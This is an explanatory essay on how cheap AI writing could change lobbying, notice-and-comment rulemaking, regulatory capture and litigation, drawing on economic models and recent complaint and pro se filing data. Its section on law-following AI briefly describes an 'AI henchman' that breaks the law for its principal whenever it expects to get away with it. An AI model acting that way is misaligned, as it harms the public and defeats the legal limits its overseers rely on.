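# How AI changes corporate lobbying, regulatory capture and the drafting of law, and what that means for AI that follows the law

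## How firms take part in making the rules they must follow

Corporate lobbying is the effort of firms to influence what legislators and regulators decide, through argument, information, help with drafting or organized pressure. In the United States it happens at every stage of lawmaking, because Congress and the federal agencies routinely turn to the businesses they regulate for facts, objections and sometimes wording. Much of this work is reading and writing, which AI systems now do cheaply. Most research on lobbying is American, so this section uses an invented rule to explain the American procedure. Suppose some members of Congress want to limit the exhaust from gasoline leaf blowers. A large manufacturer, whose cheapest model would fail any strict limit, wants the limit to be loose, or at least to take effect late.

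### The bill

A bill starts when a member of the House or Senate introduces it. A committee usually holds hearings and rewrites parts of it. Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

Before any of this happens, the manufacturer can give a friendly legislator a draft bill. Its trade association can do the same with model legislation, a bill that an outside group writes for legislators to introduce, often in many states. A model bill for leaf blowers might set a mild statewide limit and forbid cities to set stricter ones. Once a bill is in committee, the firm's lobbyists can meet the staff, its engineers can testify, and it can propose an amendment, such as a two-line exemption for engines below a certain size.

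The firm can also spend money on politics. Federal law forbids a corporation to give to a candidate for Congress from its own treasury, but the firm can run a political action committee that collects donations from its managers and shareholders and passes them on to candidates. Since the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*, it can also spend unlimited amounts on its own election advertising, provided it does not coordinate with the candidate. It can campaign on the bill itself by running advertisements or urging landscapers to call their representatives.

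The U.S. *Lobbying Disclosure Act* does not count all of this as lobbying. It defines a "lobbying contact" as a communication to certain officials on a client's behalf about legislation, rules, programs or appointments, with nineteen exceptions that include testimony before a committee, written comments in a public proceeding and formal petitions to an agency. A person who spends less than 20 percent of their time for a client on lobbying over three months is not a lobbyist for that client. The everyday sense of lobbying, any attempt to influence what legislators or regulators decide, is much broader and more useful here, because a comment letter can change a rule just as a meeting can.

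Suppose the bill passes and orders the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set the strictest exhaust limit that manufacturers can meet "at reasonable cost". Congress has left the number to the agency, as it often does. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* cites technical expertise as perhaps the most important reason for such delegation, and adds that a more precise statute leaves the agency less discretion. The vague phrase benefits the manufacturer because it turns a political question into a technical one, on which the firm holds most of the data.

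### The rule

When an agency adopts a valid rule under power that Congress has delegated, it "stands in the place of Congress and makes law," as a federal appeals court wrote in 1987. Agencies usually make rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which they publish a proposed rule, take written comments from anyone, and must consider those comments before issuing the final rule. Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* (APA) of 1946 sets out these steps.

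Firms can influence a rule before the agency proposes it. The same section gives any interested person the right to petition for a new rule, or for the amendment or repeal of an old one. HHS, the federal health department, says its agencies often hear directly from regulated groups about rules they would like changed. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), petitions and lawsuits can lead an agency to start a rulemaking, and staff then gather information through "informal conversations" with interested people and organizations. So the manufacturer's engineers may well have explained mufflers to the EPA's engineers months before a neighbor learns that a rule is coming. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also reviews drafts of significant rules and the agency's estimate of their costs and benefits, and firms can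 ask for a meeting there too.

Then the EPA publishes its proposal and opens a comment period, commonly 30 to 60 days. The manufacturer files an eighty-page comment reporting that, in its tests, the muffler needed to meet the proposed limit got hot enough to burn the user's hand. It asks for a looser limit and two more years to comply. Meanwhile, 40,000 people who dislike leaf blowers send in the same short letter.

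According to the Office of the Federal Register, an agency may not base a final rule on how many comments favor it and how many oppose it, so a pile of letters does not outweigh a firm's eighty-page comment by number alone. The agency has to reason from the record, which includes the comments and the data, expert opinion and facts it has gathered. A single comment with a new measurement can count for more than many without one. A neighbor with a good exhaust meter has the same legal standing in the process as the firm, but is less likely to own such a meter.

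The EPA's duty to commenters has grown over time. Section 553 requires only that the agency consider the relevant material and publish a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. Courts long ago read more into this, holding that an agency that left a serious objection unanswered had not reasoned its way to its decision. Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, traces how the Supreme Court went further in 2015 and described answering significant comments as a procedural duty under the APA itself, although the statute does not say this.

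Whether an agency must answer a comment depends largely on whether the comment is "significant". A comment is commonly considered significant if it is relevant and accepting its point would require the agency to change the rule. Agencies can ignore comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried deep in a long document. The test is harder to apply in other cases. Levin gives the example of a land conservancy that warned the Treasury about a tax rule for donated conservation land. One federal appeals court held that the Treasury had dismissed the warning too quickly, while another held that the same comment was too vague to need an answer.

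This duty to reply makes a comment useful to a firm even if it persuades nobody at the agency. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the agency had written a plan for 23 states whose air pollution drifts into their neighbors. Legal disputes then removed about half of those states from the plan. Industry commenters had objected that a plan with fewer states would no longer be worth its cost, and the Supreme Court halted the plan by five votes to four because the EPA had probably failed to give that objection a reasoned reply. Justice Barrett, writing for the dissenters, found only one comment in a voluminous file that raised the point, and she thought it was ambiguous at best. Levin thinks the duty is worthwhile on the whole because it makes agencies better informed and more careful, but counts the case among its drawbacks. Another drawback is the workload, since scholars have argued that well-funded groups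 can bombard an agency with comments for strategic advantage.

### Ways around the comment period

An agency can skip the comment period if it finds "good cause", which means that notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest." Emergencies and small technical corrections are the standard examples. Agencies commonly do this by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and asking for comments afterwards.

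Agencies have recently used these exceptions often. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which found that about 31 percent of the final rules issued between late January and the end of July 2025 had skipped notice and comment. One case in the paper resembles the leaf blower example. In July 2025 the EPA used an interim final rule to give oil and gas operators more time to meet limits on methane. Environmental groups sued, arguing that an approaching deadline is not an emergency. In December the agency issued a final version, and the court dismissed the challenge to the interim rule as moot. The operators had therefore gained extra months without the court deciding whether the shortcut was lawful.

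Hart-Curran and Kranz write as critics of the administration, and their paper documents what agencies did but not which firms asked for it. Still, an interim final rule would immediately give our manufacturer the delay it wants, before the neighbors could put their exhaust readings on the record.

A firm that loses at the agency can go back to the legislators it first lobbied and ask them to cancel the rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can do this with a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature, and the agency may not then reissue the rule in the same form without new permission from Congress. Lawmakers used this power once before 2017, sixteen times in 2017 and three times in 2021. Hart-Curran and Kranz report that in 2025 Congress stretched it to cover agency actions that were years old.

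### The lawsuit

The manufacturer can also sue. *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (Shedd and Cole, 2025) explains that a court may examine whether the agency stayed within the power Congress gave it, whether its choices were reasonable and adequately explained, and whether it followed the required procedure. The court can throw out a rule that fails on any of these grounds. The manufacturer would probably argue that the rule fails on all three, and would emphasize the burned hands if the EPA had said too little about them.

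The wording of the statute has mattered more in such cases since 2024, when the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges should stop deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law and settle the meaning themselves. A court now decides what "at reasonable cost" means, and whoever got those words into the bill may not know for years whether the wording will help or hurt them.

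Sometimes an agency sides with those challenging its own rule in court. Several states and industry groups sued over a 2024 EPA rule on fine soot, and the EPA defended the rule in court that December. In November 2025, under a new president, the EPA told the judges that the rule was unlawful and joined the challengers in asking them to strike it down. The judges had not ruled by mid-June 2026. If they agree, the rule will end without the public procedure that the EPA would have needed to repeal it.

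### Advocacy and capture

None of this is improper in itself. Officials who have never built a leaf blower need to hear from people who have, and if the muffler really does burn hands, the public is better off when the manufacturer says so. In *Law Proofing the Future*, an article skeptical of new technology laws in general, Dickinson (2026) points out that agencies often lack the expertise and resources to regulate new technologies and have to ask the industry's experts for guidance.

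Officials who act without such input may reach conflicting decisions, as a recent episode suggests. In July 2025 the EPA said that coke oven operators could not feasibly meet the deadlines for emission standards, and it delayed the standards without first taking comments. By the autumn it had decided that the operators faced no significant immediate difficulty, and it withdrew the delay. In November the president exempted all coke ovens for two years because, in his view, the necessary technology was unproven. Hart-Curran and Kranz argue that an ordinary comment period might have produced one reasoned answer about feasibility, which is plausible but speculative.

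Regulatory capture occurs when rules, or their enforcement, persistently serve the regulated industry instead of the public that lawmakers meant them to protect. The economist George Stigler stated the strong version in 1971, in a line Dickinson quotes: regulation is "acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Because the term describes a lasting result, a meeting, a comment or even a win on a single rule does not by itself count as capture.

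Regulatory capture and good advice are hard to tell apart because both produce similar records of meetings, a long written comment, and a final rule that has moved toward the firm's position. Distinguishing them requires knowing what the rule would have been without the firm's involvement, and whether the public would have been better or worse off under that version. The written record seldom shows either, which is a problem for most research on lobbying.

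### Where AI agents come in

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as a system that can do anything a human expert can do in front of a computer. Looser definitions require only that the system plan and act toward a goal on its own. The agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for, such as our manufacturer. An agent is intent-aligned if it reliably does what its principal intends. Developers do not yet know how to guarantee this, and a guarantee would not be enough, because some principals intend harm. Value-alignment therefore holds the agent to ethical limits, which its developer usually chooses and its principal cannot override. O'Keefe and colleagues would use the law as the limit instead. A law-following AI serves its principal but refuses orders and methods that break the law, while what they call an "AI henchman" breaks the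 law whenever that serves its principal and it expects to get away with it. They do not insist on perfect obedience to every statute, and they think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power. The *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) briefly set out several advantages of law as a standard, including the legitimacy of rules that a democracy has enacted.

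But the manufacturer broke no law in its dealings over the leaf-blower limit. A law-following agent could have drafted the exemption, written the eighty pages and prepared the lawsuit, then obeyed whatever limit resulted. Does cheap AI labor like this change who shapes the law and how fast it changes? If so, can the law still serve as the standard for AI agents whose principals help write it?

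## What economic theory predicts when lobbying gets cheaper

The manufacturer's neighbors can use the same AI as the manufacturer, so cheaper writing does not obviously favor either side in the fight over the leaf-blower limit. Long before AI could write a comment letter, economists and political scientists developed theories of why some groups press officials harder than others. Each theory still implies something about what happens when legal and political writing gets cheaper.

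### A few firms and a million neighbors

Economists call a favorable law a collective good because once anyone in a group obtains it, the whole group benefits, including those who paid nothing. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, worked out when a member would still pay for such a good alone. Suppose the law is worth $V_g$ to the group and costs $C$ to obtain, and a member gets a fraction $F_i$ of its value. That member gains by paying the whole cost whenever $F_i > C/V_g$.

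Suppose a loose limit is worth 10 million dollars to four manufacturers, half of it to the largest, and a good technical comment costs 200,000 dollars. The largest firm will pay for the comment by itself and the other three will ride free. A strict limit might be worth 20 million dollars to a million neighbors, but that is only 20 dollars each, and nobody spends 200,000 dollars to gain 20. If AI makes the comment a hundred times cheaper, it still costs 2,000 dollars. (These numbers are made up, like the others about leaf blowers below.)

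But the neighbor with the most at stake matters more than the average one. Olson expected groups with very unequal stakes to do better, because one member may care enough to act alone. A neighbor who runs a recording studio next to a golf course might lose 5,000 dollars a year to leaf blowers, and would now pay for the comment. An agency has to answer a significant comment even if only one person submits it, so one such neighbor could make a difference.

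Olson also thought that large groups face higher costs of organizing. They have to find their members, agree on who pays and keep the organization running, and they must meet a minimum cost before they get any benefit. Elhauge (1991), in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?*, adds the cost of information: a group must monitor legislatures and agencies, work out how a proposal would affect its members, and tell them. Much of this work is reading and writing, so cheap AI should help some new groups form. But each neighbor would still get only a millionth of the benefit and could still leave the work to someone else.

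### What industries buy and who pushes back

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, treated regulation as something that industries demand and political parties supply. An industry may want subsidies, barriers against new competitors, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices. In return, it offers votes and resources, such as campaign contributions.

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. The limits were looser in states with many farm trucks, good roads, and long average rail hauls, on which trucks competed less with trains. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Stigler's other test, on when states began to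 license occupations, gave much weaker results, and more than half of its estimates were not statistically significant.

The theory gives two reasons to think cheaper lobbying would spread influence more widely. First, Stigler argued that politics filters out weak preferences, because a voter who loses a few dollars from a policy will not spend more than that to discover and oppose it. In his view, cheaper information for citizens would reduce this filtering. Second, the smallest industries mostly cannot afford to lobby, because the cost of obtaining a law does not shrink in proportion to the industry. Lower costs would let some of them lobby, but they might ask for favors of their own.

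Stigler's claim that industry acquires regulation "as a rule" is too strong. A retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of his article, and a survey of regulation theories on FindLaw points out that companies oppose many environmental and safety rules because these cut their profits. But firms can benefit even from burdensome rules. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that large drug companies bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small ones. AI could weaken large companies' advantage where such a burden is mostly paperwork.

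In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, Becker (1983) gave the opposition a larger role. Groups differ in how efficiently they produce political pressure, and income moves from the less efficient groups to the more efficient ones. But the losers lose more than the winners gain, a difference economists call a deadweight cost. As this cost grows, the winners have less reason to press for the transfer and the losers have more reason to resist it. An exemption that saved the manufacturer a little and cost the neighbors a great deal should therefore meet more resistance than one that merely shifted money between them.

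Becker's theory implies that when lobbying gets cheaper, what matters is whose efficiency improves more. If everyone's improves equally, the gain may be mostly wasted. On FindLaw's account of Becker, all groups would be better off if they cut their spending on pressure by equal amounts. No group will do so alone, because it would lose influence to the others.

### Lobbyists as extra staff

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. If they were buying votes, they would concentrate on undecided legislators instead. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, also found the supposed prices of votes suspiciously low. An earlier study had estimated that farm groups won votes on a 1985 farm bill with only about 180 dollars in extra contributions.

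They proposed that lobbying is mainly free labor for legislators. A legislator cares about many issues and has too few staff to work on them all. On the one issue where they agree, the lobbyist offers policy analysis, help with drafting, and information about who will vote which way. This help gives the legislator time to do more on that issue, without changing their mind about it.

The effect depends on the kind of help the lobbyist gives. If a lobbyist writes a speech that the legislator was going to give anyway, the office can use most of the time saved on other issues. More often, Hall and Deardorff think, the help works like a matching grant. The lobbyist suggests an amendment, the legislator likes it, and an assistant drops other work to develop it with the lobbyist. The office then spends more time on the lobbyist's issue and less on some other issue. Hall and Miler later extended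 the idea to agencies, arguing that lobbyists subsidize legislators who challenge agency decisions. For example, a manufacturer's staff may have done much of the work behind a senator's letter to the EPA about burned hands.

This theory fits AI more directly than the others, because AI supplies the same kind of labor as lobbyists do. A lobbyist with AI can help more allies, and help each of them more. But legislators' offices can also use AI themselves, which should make the lobbyist's drafts less valuable. A legislator who dislikes leaf blowers could then produce a decent bill without help from a well-funded group. It is hard to say which effect would be larger. Hall and Deardorff's lobbyists cannot supply the legislator's own effort, contacts and standing with colleagues, and AI does not obviously supply them either. A group without allies in the legislature would gain little from better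 drafts.

### A contest with numbers

These theories mostly treat influence as relative. Elhauge writes that, under interest group theory, a group's success depends on whether it outdoes other groups, not on the absolute level of its effort. A simple model named after the economist Gordon Tullock shows what happens when effort becomes cheaper.

Two sides compete over one decision. Side $i$ values winning at $V_i$, puts in effort $x_i$, and pays $c_i$ for each unit of effort. Its chance of winning is its share of the total effort:

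$$p_i = \frac{x_i}{x_1+x_2}$$

Each side chooses its effort to maximize $V_i p_i - c_i x_i$, its expected winnings minus its spending. Extra effort always helps, but by less and less, so a side stops when one more unit would cost as much as it adds. For the two sides this means

$$\frac{V_1 x_2}{(x_1+x_2)^2} = c_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{V_2 x_1}{(x_1+x_2)^2} = c_2.$$

Dividing one equation by the other gives $x_1/x_2 = (V_1/c_1)/(V_2/c_2)$, and therefore

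$$p_1 = \frac{V_1/c_1}{V_1/c_1 + V_2/c_2}.$$

Multiplying each equation by that side's effort shows that side $i$ spends $c_i x_i = V_i\,p_1 p_2$. Subtracting this from $V_i p_i$ leaves an expected gain of $V_i p_i^2$.

Side 1 is the manufacturer, with $V_1 = 100$, and side 2 is the neighbors, with $V_2 = 10$. Each initially pays 1 per unit of effort. These values are illustrative. The table shows what happens when the price of effort falls to 0.1.

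| Who gets cheaper effort | Firm's chance of winning | Firm's spending | Neighbors' spending | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 91% | 8.3 | 0.83 | 9.1 |
| Both sides | 91% | 8.3 | 0.83 | 91 |
| Only the neighbors | 50% | 25 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Only the firm | 99% | 0.98 | 0.10 | 9.9 |

When both sides get the same AI, their odds of winning and their spending stay the same, but the agency receives ten times as much to read. If only the neighbors' costs fall, the contest becomes even and the firm triples its spending to keep up. If only the firm's costs fall, it wins almost every time while spending about an eighth of what it did before, because the neighbors have nearly given up. Lower spending on lobbying could therefore reflect greater dominance, which makes it harder to measure influence in dollars.

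So far the only cost of taking part has been effort. In practice the neighbors may first need to set up an association or hire a lawyer before they can file anything useful. With equal costs of effort, their expected gain from the contest is $10 \times (1/11)^2$, or about 0.083. A fixed fee of 0.5 would therefore keep them out, and the firm would win with almost no effort. If AI cut the fee to 0.05, they would enter. They would still lose 91 percent of the time, but the firm would have to spend 8.3 on the contest.

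A lower fee also brings the firm into contests it used to ignore. Suppose a minor provision in a small state is worth 0.3 to the firm and 0.03 to the neighbors there. At a fee of 0.5, neither side takes part. At 0.05, the firm takes part and the neighbors do not, so the firm gets the provision unopposed, even though the same drop in the fee allows the neighbors in the big contest to take part.

### Does cheap AI equalize or amplify?

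Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, raised the hope that AI would make lobbying more affordable, particularly for non-profits and citizens, and so "democratize" some kinds of influence. Elhauge's article, which is about courts and predates AI lobbying, gives some support to this hope. Elhauge argued that raising the cost of legal change can favor small, intense groups because it discourages their opponents even more. Lowering the cost might then help those opponents more.

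Nay conceded that campaign donations arguably matter more than any writing task. Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Write Our Laws* starts from a similar point but makes the opposite prediction. It argues that AI will mostly amplify the advantages of those who already have access and financing, because AI cannot supply either. The essay also predicts that AI will let lobbyists work in many states at once and will produce large amounts of microlegislation, small provisions that serve a narrow interest and are easy to overlook. The minor provision in the small state illustrates how that could happen without any change in the odds of winning major fights.

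The contest model can represent both predictions. Suppose each unit of effort needs a fixed amount of writing and a fixed amount of access, and costs each side 1 in total. The firm already employs well-connected lobbyists, so access makes up only 0.1 of its cost and writing the other 0.9. The neighbors know nobody at the agency, so access makes up half of their cost and writing the other half. If writing becomes ten times cheaper for both, the firm's unit cost falls to 0.19 and the neighbors' only to 0.55, which raises the firm's chance of winning from 91 to 97 percent.

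With the shares swapped, it falls to 78 percent. The swapped shares could be more accurate if the firm spends most of its budget on former officials and fundraising dinners, while the neighbors have a sympathetic council member and lack only a competent report. So the disagreement is largely about which side now spends more of its budget on work that AI can do. Experiments can partly resolve this by testing whose lobbying work improves most with AI, but they can't measure how much a fundraising dinner is worth.

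Access may not always favor the rich. Hall and Deardorff report that legislators regularly call on public interest groups that have no money to give, partly because of their reputation for accurate research. They also suspect that contributions buy access mainly to legislators who already agree with the donor. Still, they conclude that groups that can pay for more analysis and lobbyists keep an advantage, even if no legislator does anything improper. Lobbyists need time to build trust and can lose it with one lie. Marc Galanter's account of why frequent users of the legal system tend to win also suggests that newcomers need more than good documents.

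The model leaves out the fact that officials' attention is limited too. If the EPA received ten times as many pages and read a random tenth of them, the odds would stay the same. If its staff skimmed everything, extra effort would matter less and the weaker side would gain. For instance, if only the square root of each side's effort counted, the firm would win 76 percent of the time instead of 91. Busy officials seem more likely to start with the names they know, which would help the firm.

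The model also treats the neighbors as one person with a stake of 10, although a million of them may together stand to lose 200. The lower number reflects free riding. *When Olson Meets Dahl*, a theoretical paper on two competing interest groups, similarly finds that free riding weakens a group's influence, so that lobbying reflects people's preferences imperfectly. If AI helped the neighbors act on their full stake of 200, the firm's chance would fall to one in three, even with no change in the cost of effort. That would be a larger shift than any in the table, but also the one that cheaper writing alone is least likely to produce, because people would still have to join and contribute.

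Cheaper lobbying may also change the value of a win. Elhauge draws on William Landes and Richard Posner's argument that obstacles to legal change make a favorable law more valuable to the group that wins it, because opponents find it harder to undo. The obstacles also make the law harder to win, so Elhauge considers the net effect on lobbying ambiguous. Landes and Posner's argument should work in reverse when change gets cheaper. If the neighbors could afford to reopen the leaf-blower limit every year, a single win would be worth less to the manufacturer. In the model, halving both sides' stakes leaves the odds unchanged and halves the spending on each round, but there may be many more rounds.

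## Why frequent users of the legal system tend to win, and whether cheap legal help changes that

The contest model treated the leaf-blower limit as a single fight, but the manufacturer, unlike most of its neighbors, will return for the next rule and the next lawsuit. In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* that this difference explains much of who wins in court. Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?*, call Galanter's essay perhaps the most influential article ever published in the study of law and society.

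Galanter began with the parties to a case rather than the rules or the judges. *Afterword* later restated the distinction between repeat players, who take part in many similar cases over time, and one-shotters, who go to court only occasionally. Insurers and landlords are typical repeat players, and people getting divorced are typical one-shotters. Repeat players are usually richer, but not always. Someone arrested for drunkenness every month, for example, is often in court but gains little from the experience.

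### What repeat players can do

Suppose hot mufflers burn 200 customers and all of them sue the manufacturer. The firm wrote its warning label and warranty with lawsuits in mind before anyone got hurt. It can pay for one expert study of mufflers and use it in all 200 cases. Its lawyers know the judges' habits and which clerk will fix a filing error over the phone. Opposing lawyers know from experience whether the firm carries out its threats to go to trial, which gives it a reputation to bargain with that a customer lacks.

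The firm can also benefit from its customers' need to avoid risk. If each claim has an even chance of winning 100,000 dollars, it is worth 50,000 on average. A customer who cannot afford to end up with nothing may accept 30,000. The firm can risk losing any one trial because it cares about the total, and if all 200 customers settle at that price, it pays 4 million dollars less than it would expect to pay at trial.

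Galanter's argument about precedent matters most for the question of who shapes the law. Suppose one customer suing a leaf-blower company is a surgeon who followed the manual and has a video of the accident, and another had removed the muffler's guard. The company settles generously with the surgeon but fights the other case through trial and appeal, and wins a ruling that manufacturers need not warn about heat that any user would expect. The surgeon has no reason to refuse the settlement, since she will probably never sue a leaf-blower company again. But the ruling will hurt later customers, including some with cases as good as hers. Over many years, such choices will tend to produce precedents that favor repeat players, even if every judge is fair.

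Galanter also lists lobbying as an advantage, because a party that expects many cases gains from a rule that helps it in all of them. Repeat players also learn which rules change what happens in practice, rather than existing mostly on paper, so they can save their effort for those.

Courts add to these advantages because they wait for the parties to bring cases and evidence, which rewards parties who can do so. Courts are also overloaded, which Galanter thought would make judges eager to clear their dockets and lead courts to adopt rules that discourage new cases. This mostly helps whoever already has the money or benefits from existing law.

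### Tests of the theory

Court records mostly support the idea that frequent users of the legal system tend to win. According to *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (online 2024), earlier studies generally found that governments win more often than businesses, which win more often than individuals. People who sue in federal court without a lawyer do especially badly. They lost 96 percent of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

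The size of the advantage is less clear. Stanton Wheeler and colleagues (1987), in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, examined about 5,900 decisions of 16 state supreme courts from 1870 to 1970 and found that stronger parties had an advantage of only about five percentage points. Reginald Sheehan and colleagues (1992) studied the U.S. Supreme Court from 1953 to 1988. They found little evidence that richer or more experienced parties did better, but the justices' ideology mattered a good deal.

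These results do not refute Galanter's theory, because win rates are a poor measure of an advantage that works partly through settlement. A firm that settles its weak cases should win more of those it fights. But one-shotters' lawyers drop weak cases too, and both sides have had years to settle or drop a case before it reaches a supreme court. This also makes the theory hard to test with court statistics.

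The retrospective *A Classic at 25* raises a different objection, that the power of the "haves" depends relatively little on doing well in court. If so, helping individuals with lawsuits would leave most of that power intact. Some of it presumably comes from influencing the rules before anyone sues.

### Repeat players in rulemaking

Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, studied all 88,925 comments on five proposed federal climate and energy rules, on subjects from washing machines to power lines. They counted technical keywords to see which issues each commenter raised. They had found in earlier work on these rules that individuals sent 98 percent of the comments.

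Most of the comments from individuals were copies of fewer than ten templates, and the great majority addressed only climate change. One retired man began with a paragraph about his 40 years of commuting by bicycle and how drivers had changed since the pandemic, then pasted in a form letter. Holm and Goodwin think that individuals are best placed to contribute experience like this. But courts mostly fault agencies for ignoring technical and legal arguments, so agencies have little reason to look for personal experience.

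Large organizations covered many issues in detail, which Holm and Goodwin call "packing the record" for a later lawsuit. Environmental groups such as the Sierra Club do this too, so not all repeat players in rulemaking are businesses.

Holm and Goodwin work at the Center for Progressive Reform, which favors stronger regulation, and they did not choose the five rules as a representative sample. Their keyword counts show what commenters wrote about, but not whether a comment changed a rule. Still, the gap they describe is large. As one remedy, they discuss giving individuals technical help with their comments, which AI can now provide cheaply, but they warn that this would probably start an "arms race" in which industry files even more.

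### What cheap legal labor erodes and what it leaves

AI should erode the advantages that consist mainly of legal labor. A customer with a burned hand can now use it to cheaply find the relevant statute, draft a complaint in the proper format and prepare a reply to a motion. The manufacturer can still spread the cost of its research over 200 cases, but this is a smaller advantage when research for a single case is almost free.

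But the customer still has only one case, so she can't accept losses in some cases to do better over many. She also has no more reason than before to turn down a good settlement to help future plaintiffs. Her AI can read published decisions but not the firm's confidential settlements, while the firm knows what it paid in each one. A well-written letter probably can't replace a lawyer's long acquaintance with the officials who read it.

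Cheap legal work could even strengthen some of the firm's advantages. If appeals cost a tenth as much, the firm can prepare more of them and pursue only those assigned to sympathetic judges. It can also use AI to search its own files to learn which kinds of plaintiffs accept low offers.

*The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) gives some idea of how useful help with documents is by itself. It studied tenants facing eviction in a Massachusetts court, all of whom could get help with their court forms. A randomly chosen group was also offered a lawyer for the whole case. About two-thirds of that group kept their homes, compared with one-third of the others. A companion experiment in another Massachusetts court, where the comparison group could get a lawyer for the day, found no clear difference. Today's AI can do far more than help with a form, so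 the first result may understate what AI offers tenants.

Galanter saw more promise in organizing one-shotters so that they could act as a repeat player, as a tenants' union does. Advicenow's *Why the "haves" come out ahead* treats such coordinated action as the main question about reform in Galanter's essay. An AI service that handled thousands of similar disputes could also learn from their outcomes. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) points out that claims companies have long submitted compensation claims in bulk, for example over delayed flights. But such a company would choose which cases to fight based on its own profit, and might settle one that could have set a good precedent.

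### Consumer complaints

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a U.S. agency, forwards people's complaints to financial companies and expects an answer within 15 days, or 60 if the company needs longer. This makes it a cheap way for a one-shotter to confront a repeat player. Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports that complaints had risen fivefold by September 2026 because AI let ordinary people file them. The agency's own figures, from the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), show the following:

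| Year | Complaints |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

The 2025 total is four times the 2023 total and almost seven times the 2021 total. A fivefold rise to the 2025 total would have started from about 1.3 million, which suggests a comparison with 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. So the fivefold figure is about right, but the rise had already happened by the end of 2025.

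AI's part in the increase is much less certain. Complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In 2025, 88 percent of them concerned credit or consumer reporting, where one person can complain about up to four companies in one session. The CFPB also cites credit repair firms, financial advice on social media and people who return to complain again. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* adds payment scams and publicity about the agency's possible closure. The scams can explain only a little of the increase, since complaints about money transfers and virtual currencies together made up less than 2 percent of the total.

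Chen and the CFPB also disagree about who is using AI. The agency blames "bad actors" who flood it with duplicate and spurious complaints. Chen, citing Schmitz's research, points to people who previously found the forms too difficult. But Schmitz and colleagues write that their method does not permit causal claims.

The CFPB's own numbers give its explanation limited support. Companies returned about 470,000 complaints because they suspected fraud, roughly 8 percent of those they received, and one credit bureau returned more than nine-tenths of them. Companies reported giving non-monetary relief, such as correcting a credit report, in 37 percent of cases. That suggests many complaints had some merit, although a company may also delete a disputed entry because checking it would cost more.

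AI clearly weakens one defense that credit bureaus, as repeat players, have against complaints. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, their software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases. A chatbot can easily word each complaint differently, whether for a real victim of an error or a credit repair firm with a thousand clients.

### Lawsuits without a lawyer

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' suits. From 2005 to 2022, about 11 percent of cases involved someone without a lawyer. In fiscal year 2025, the share reached 16.8 percent, or 41,490 cases, up from an earlier average of about 23,200 cases. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives a count of 29,323 for 2026 as of May.

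Nearly all the growth came from people who sue, while the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. The growth was concentrated in fields such as civil rights and consumer credit, where much of the work is giving a clear account of the facts. Patent and securities cases hardly changed. Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on a sample of complaints, including some by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026.

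This timing makes it likely that AI contributed, but everyone got access to it at once, so there is no comparison group. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points to rising consumer debt as a possible cause and notes that pro se filings also grew by nearly 13 percent between 2007 and 2013. But the economy alone can't easily explain the 2025 total, which was almost 80 percent above the earlier average.

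People without lawyers are filing more lawsuits, but they are no more likely to win. Among their cases that ended within 180 days, they won outright less than 1 percent of the time both before and after AI arrived. Judges dismissed 60 percent of these cases before and 63 percent after, and the share that settled rose from about 20 to 23 percent. Because there were so many more cases, the number of settlements per quarter rose from roughly 390 to more than 900. More people are therefore getting something from the companies and agencies they sue, though how much is unknown.

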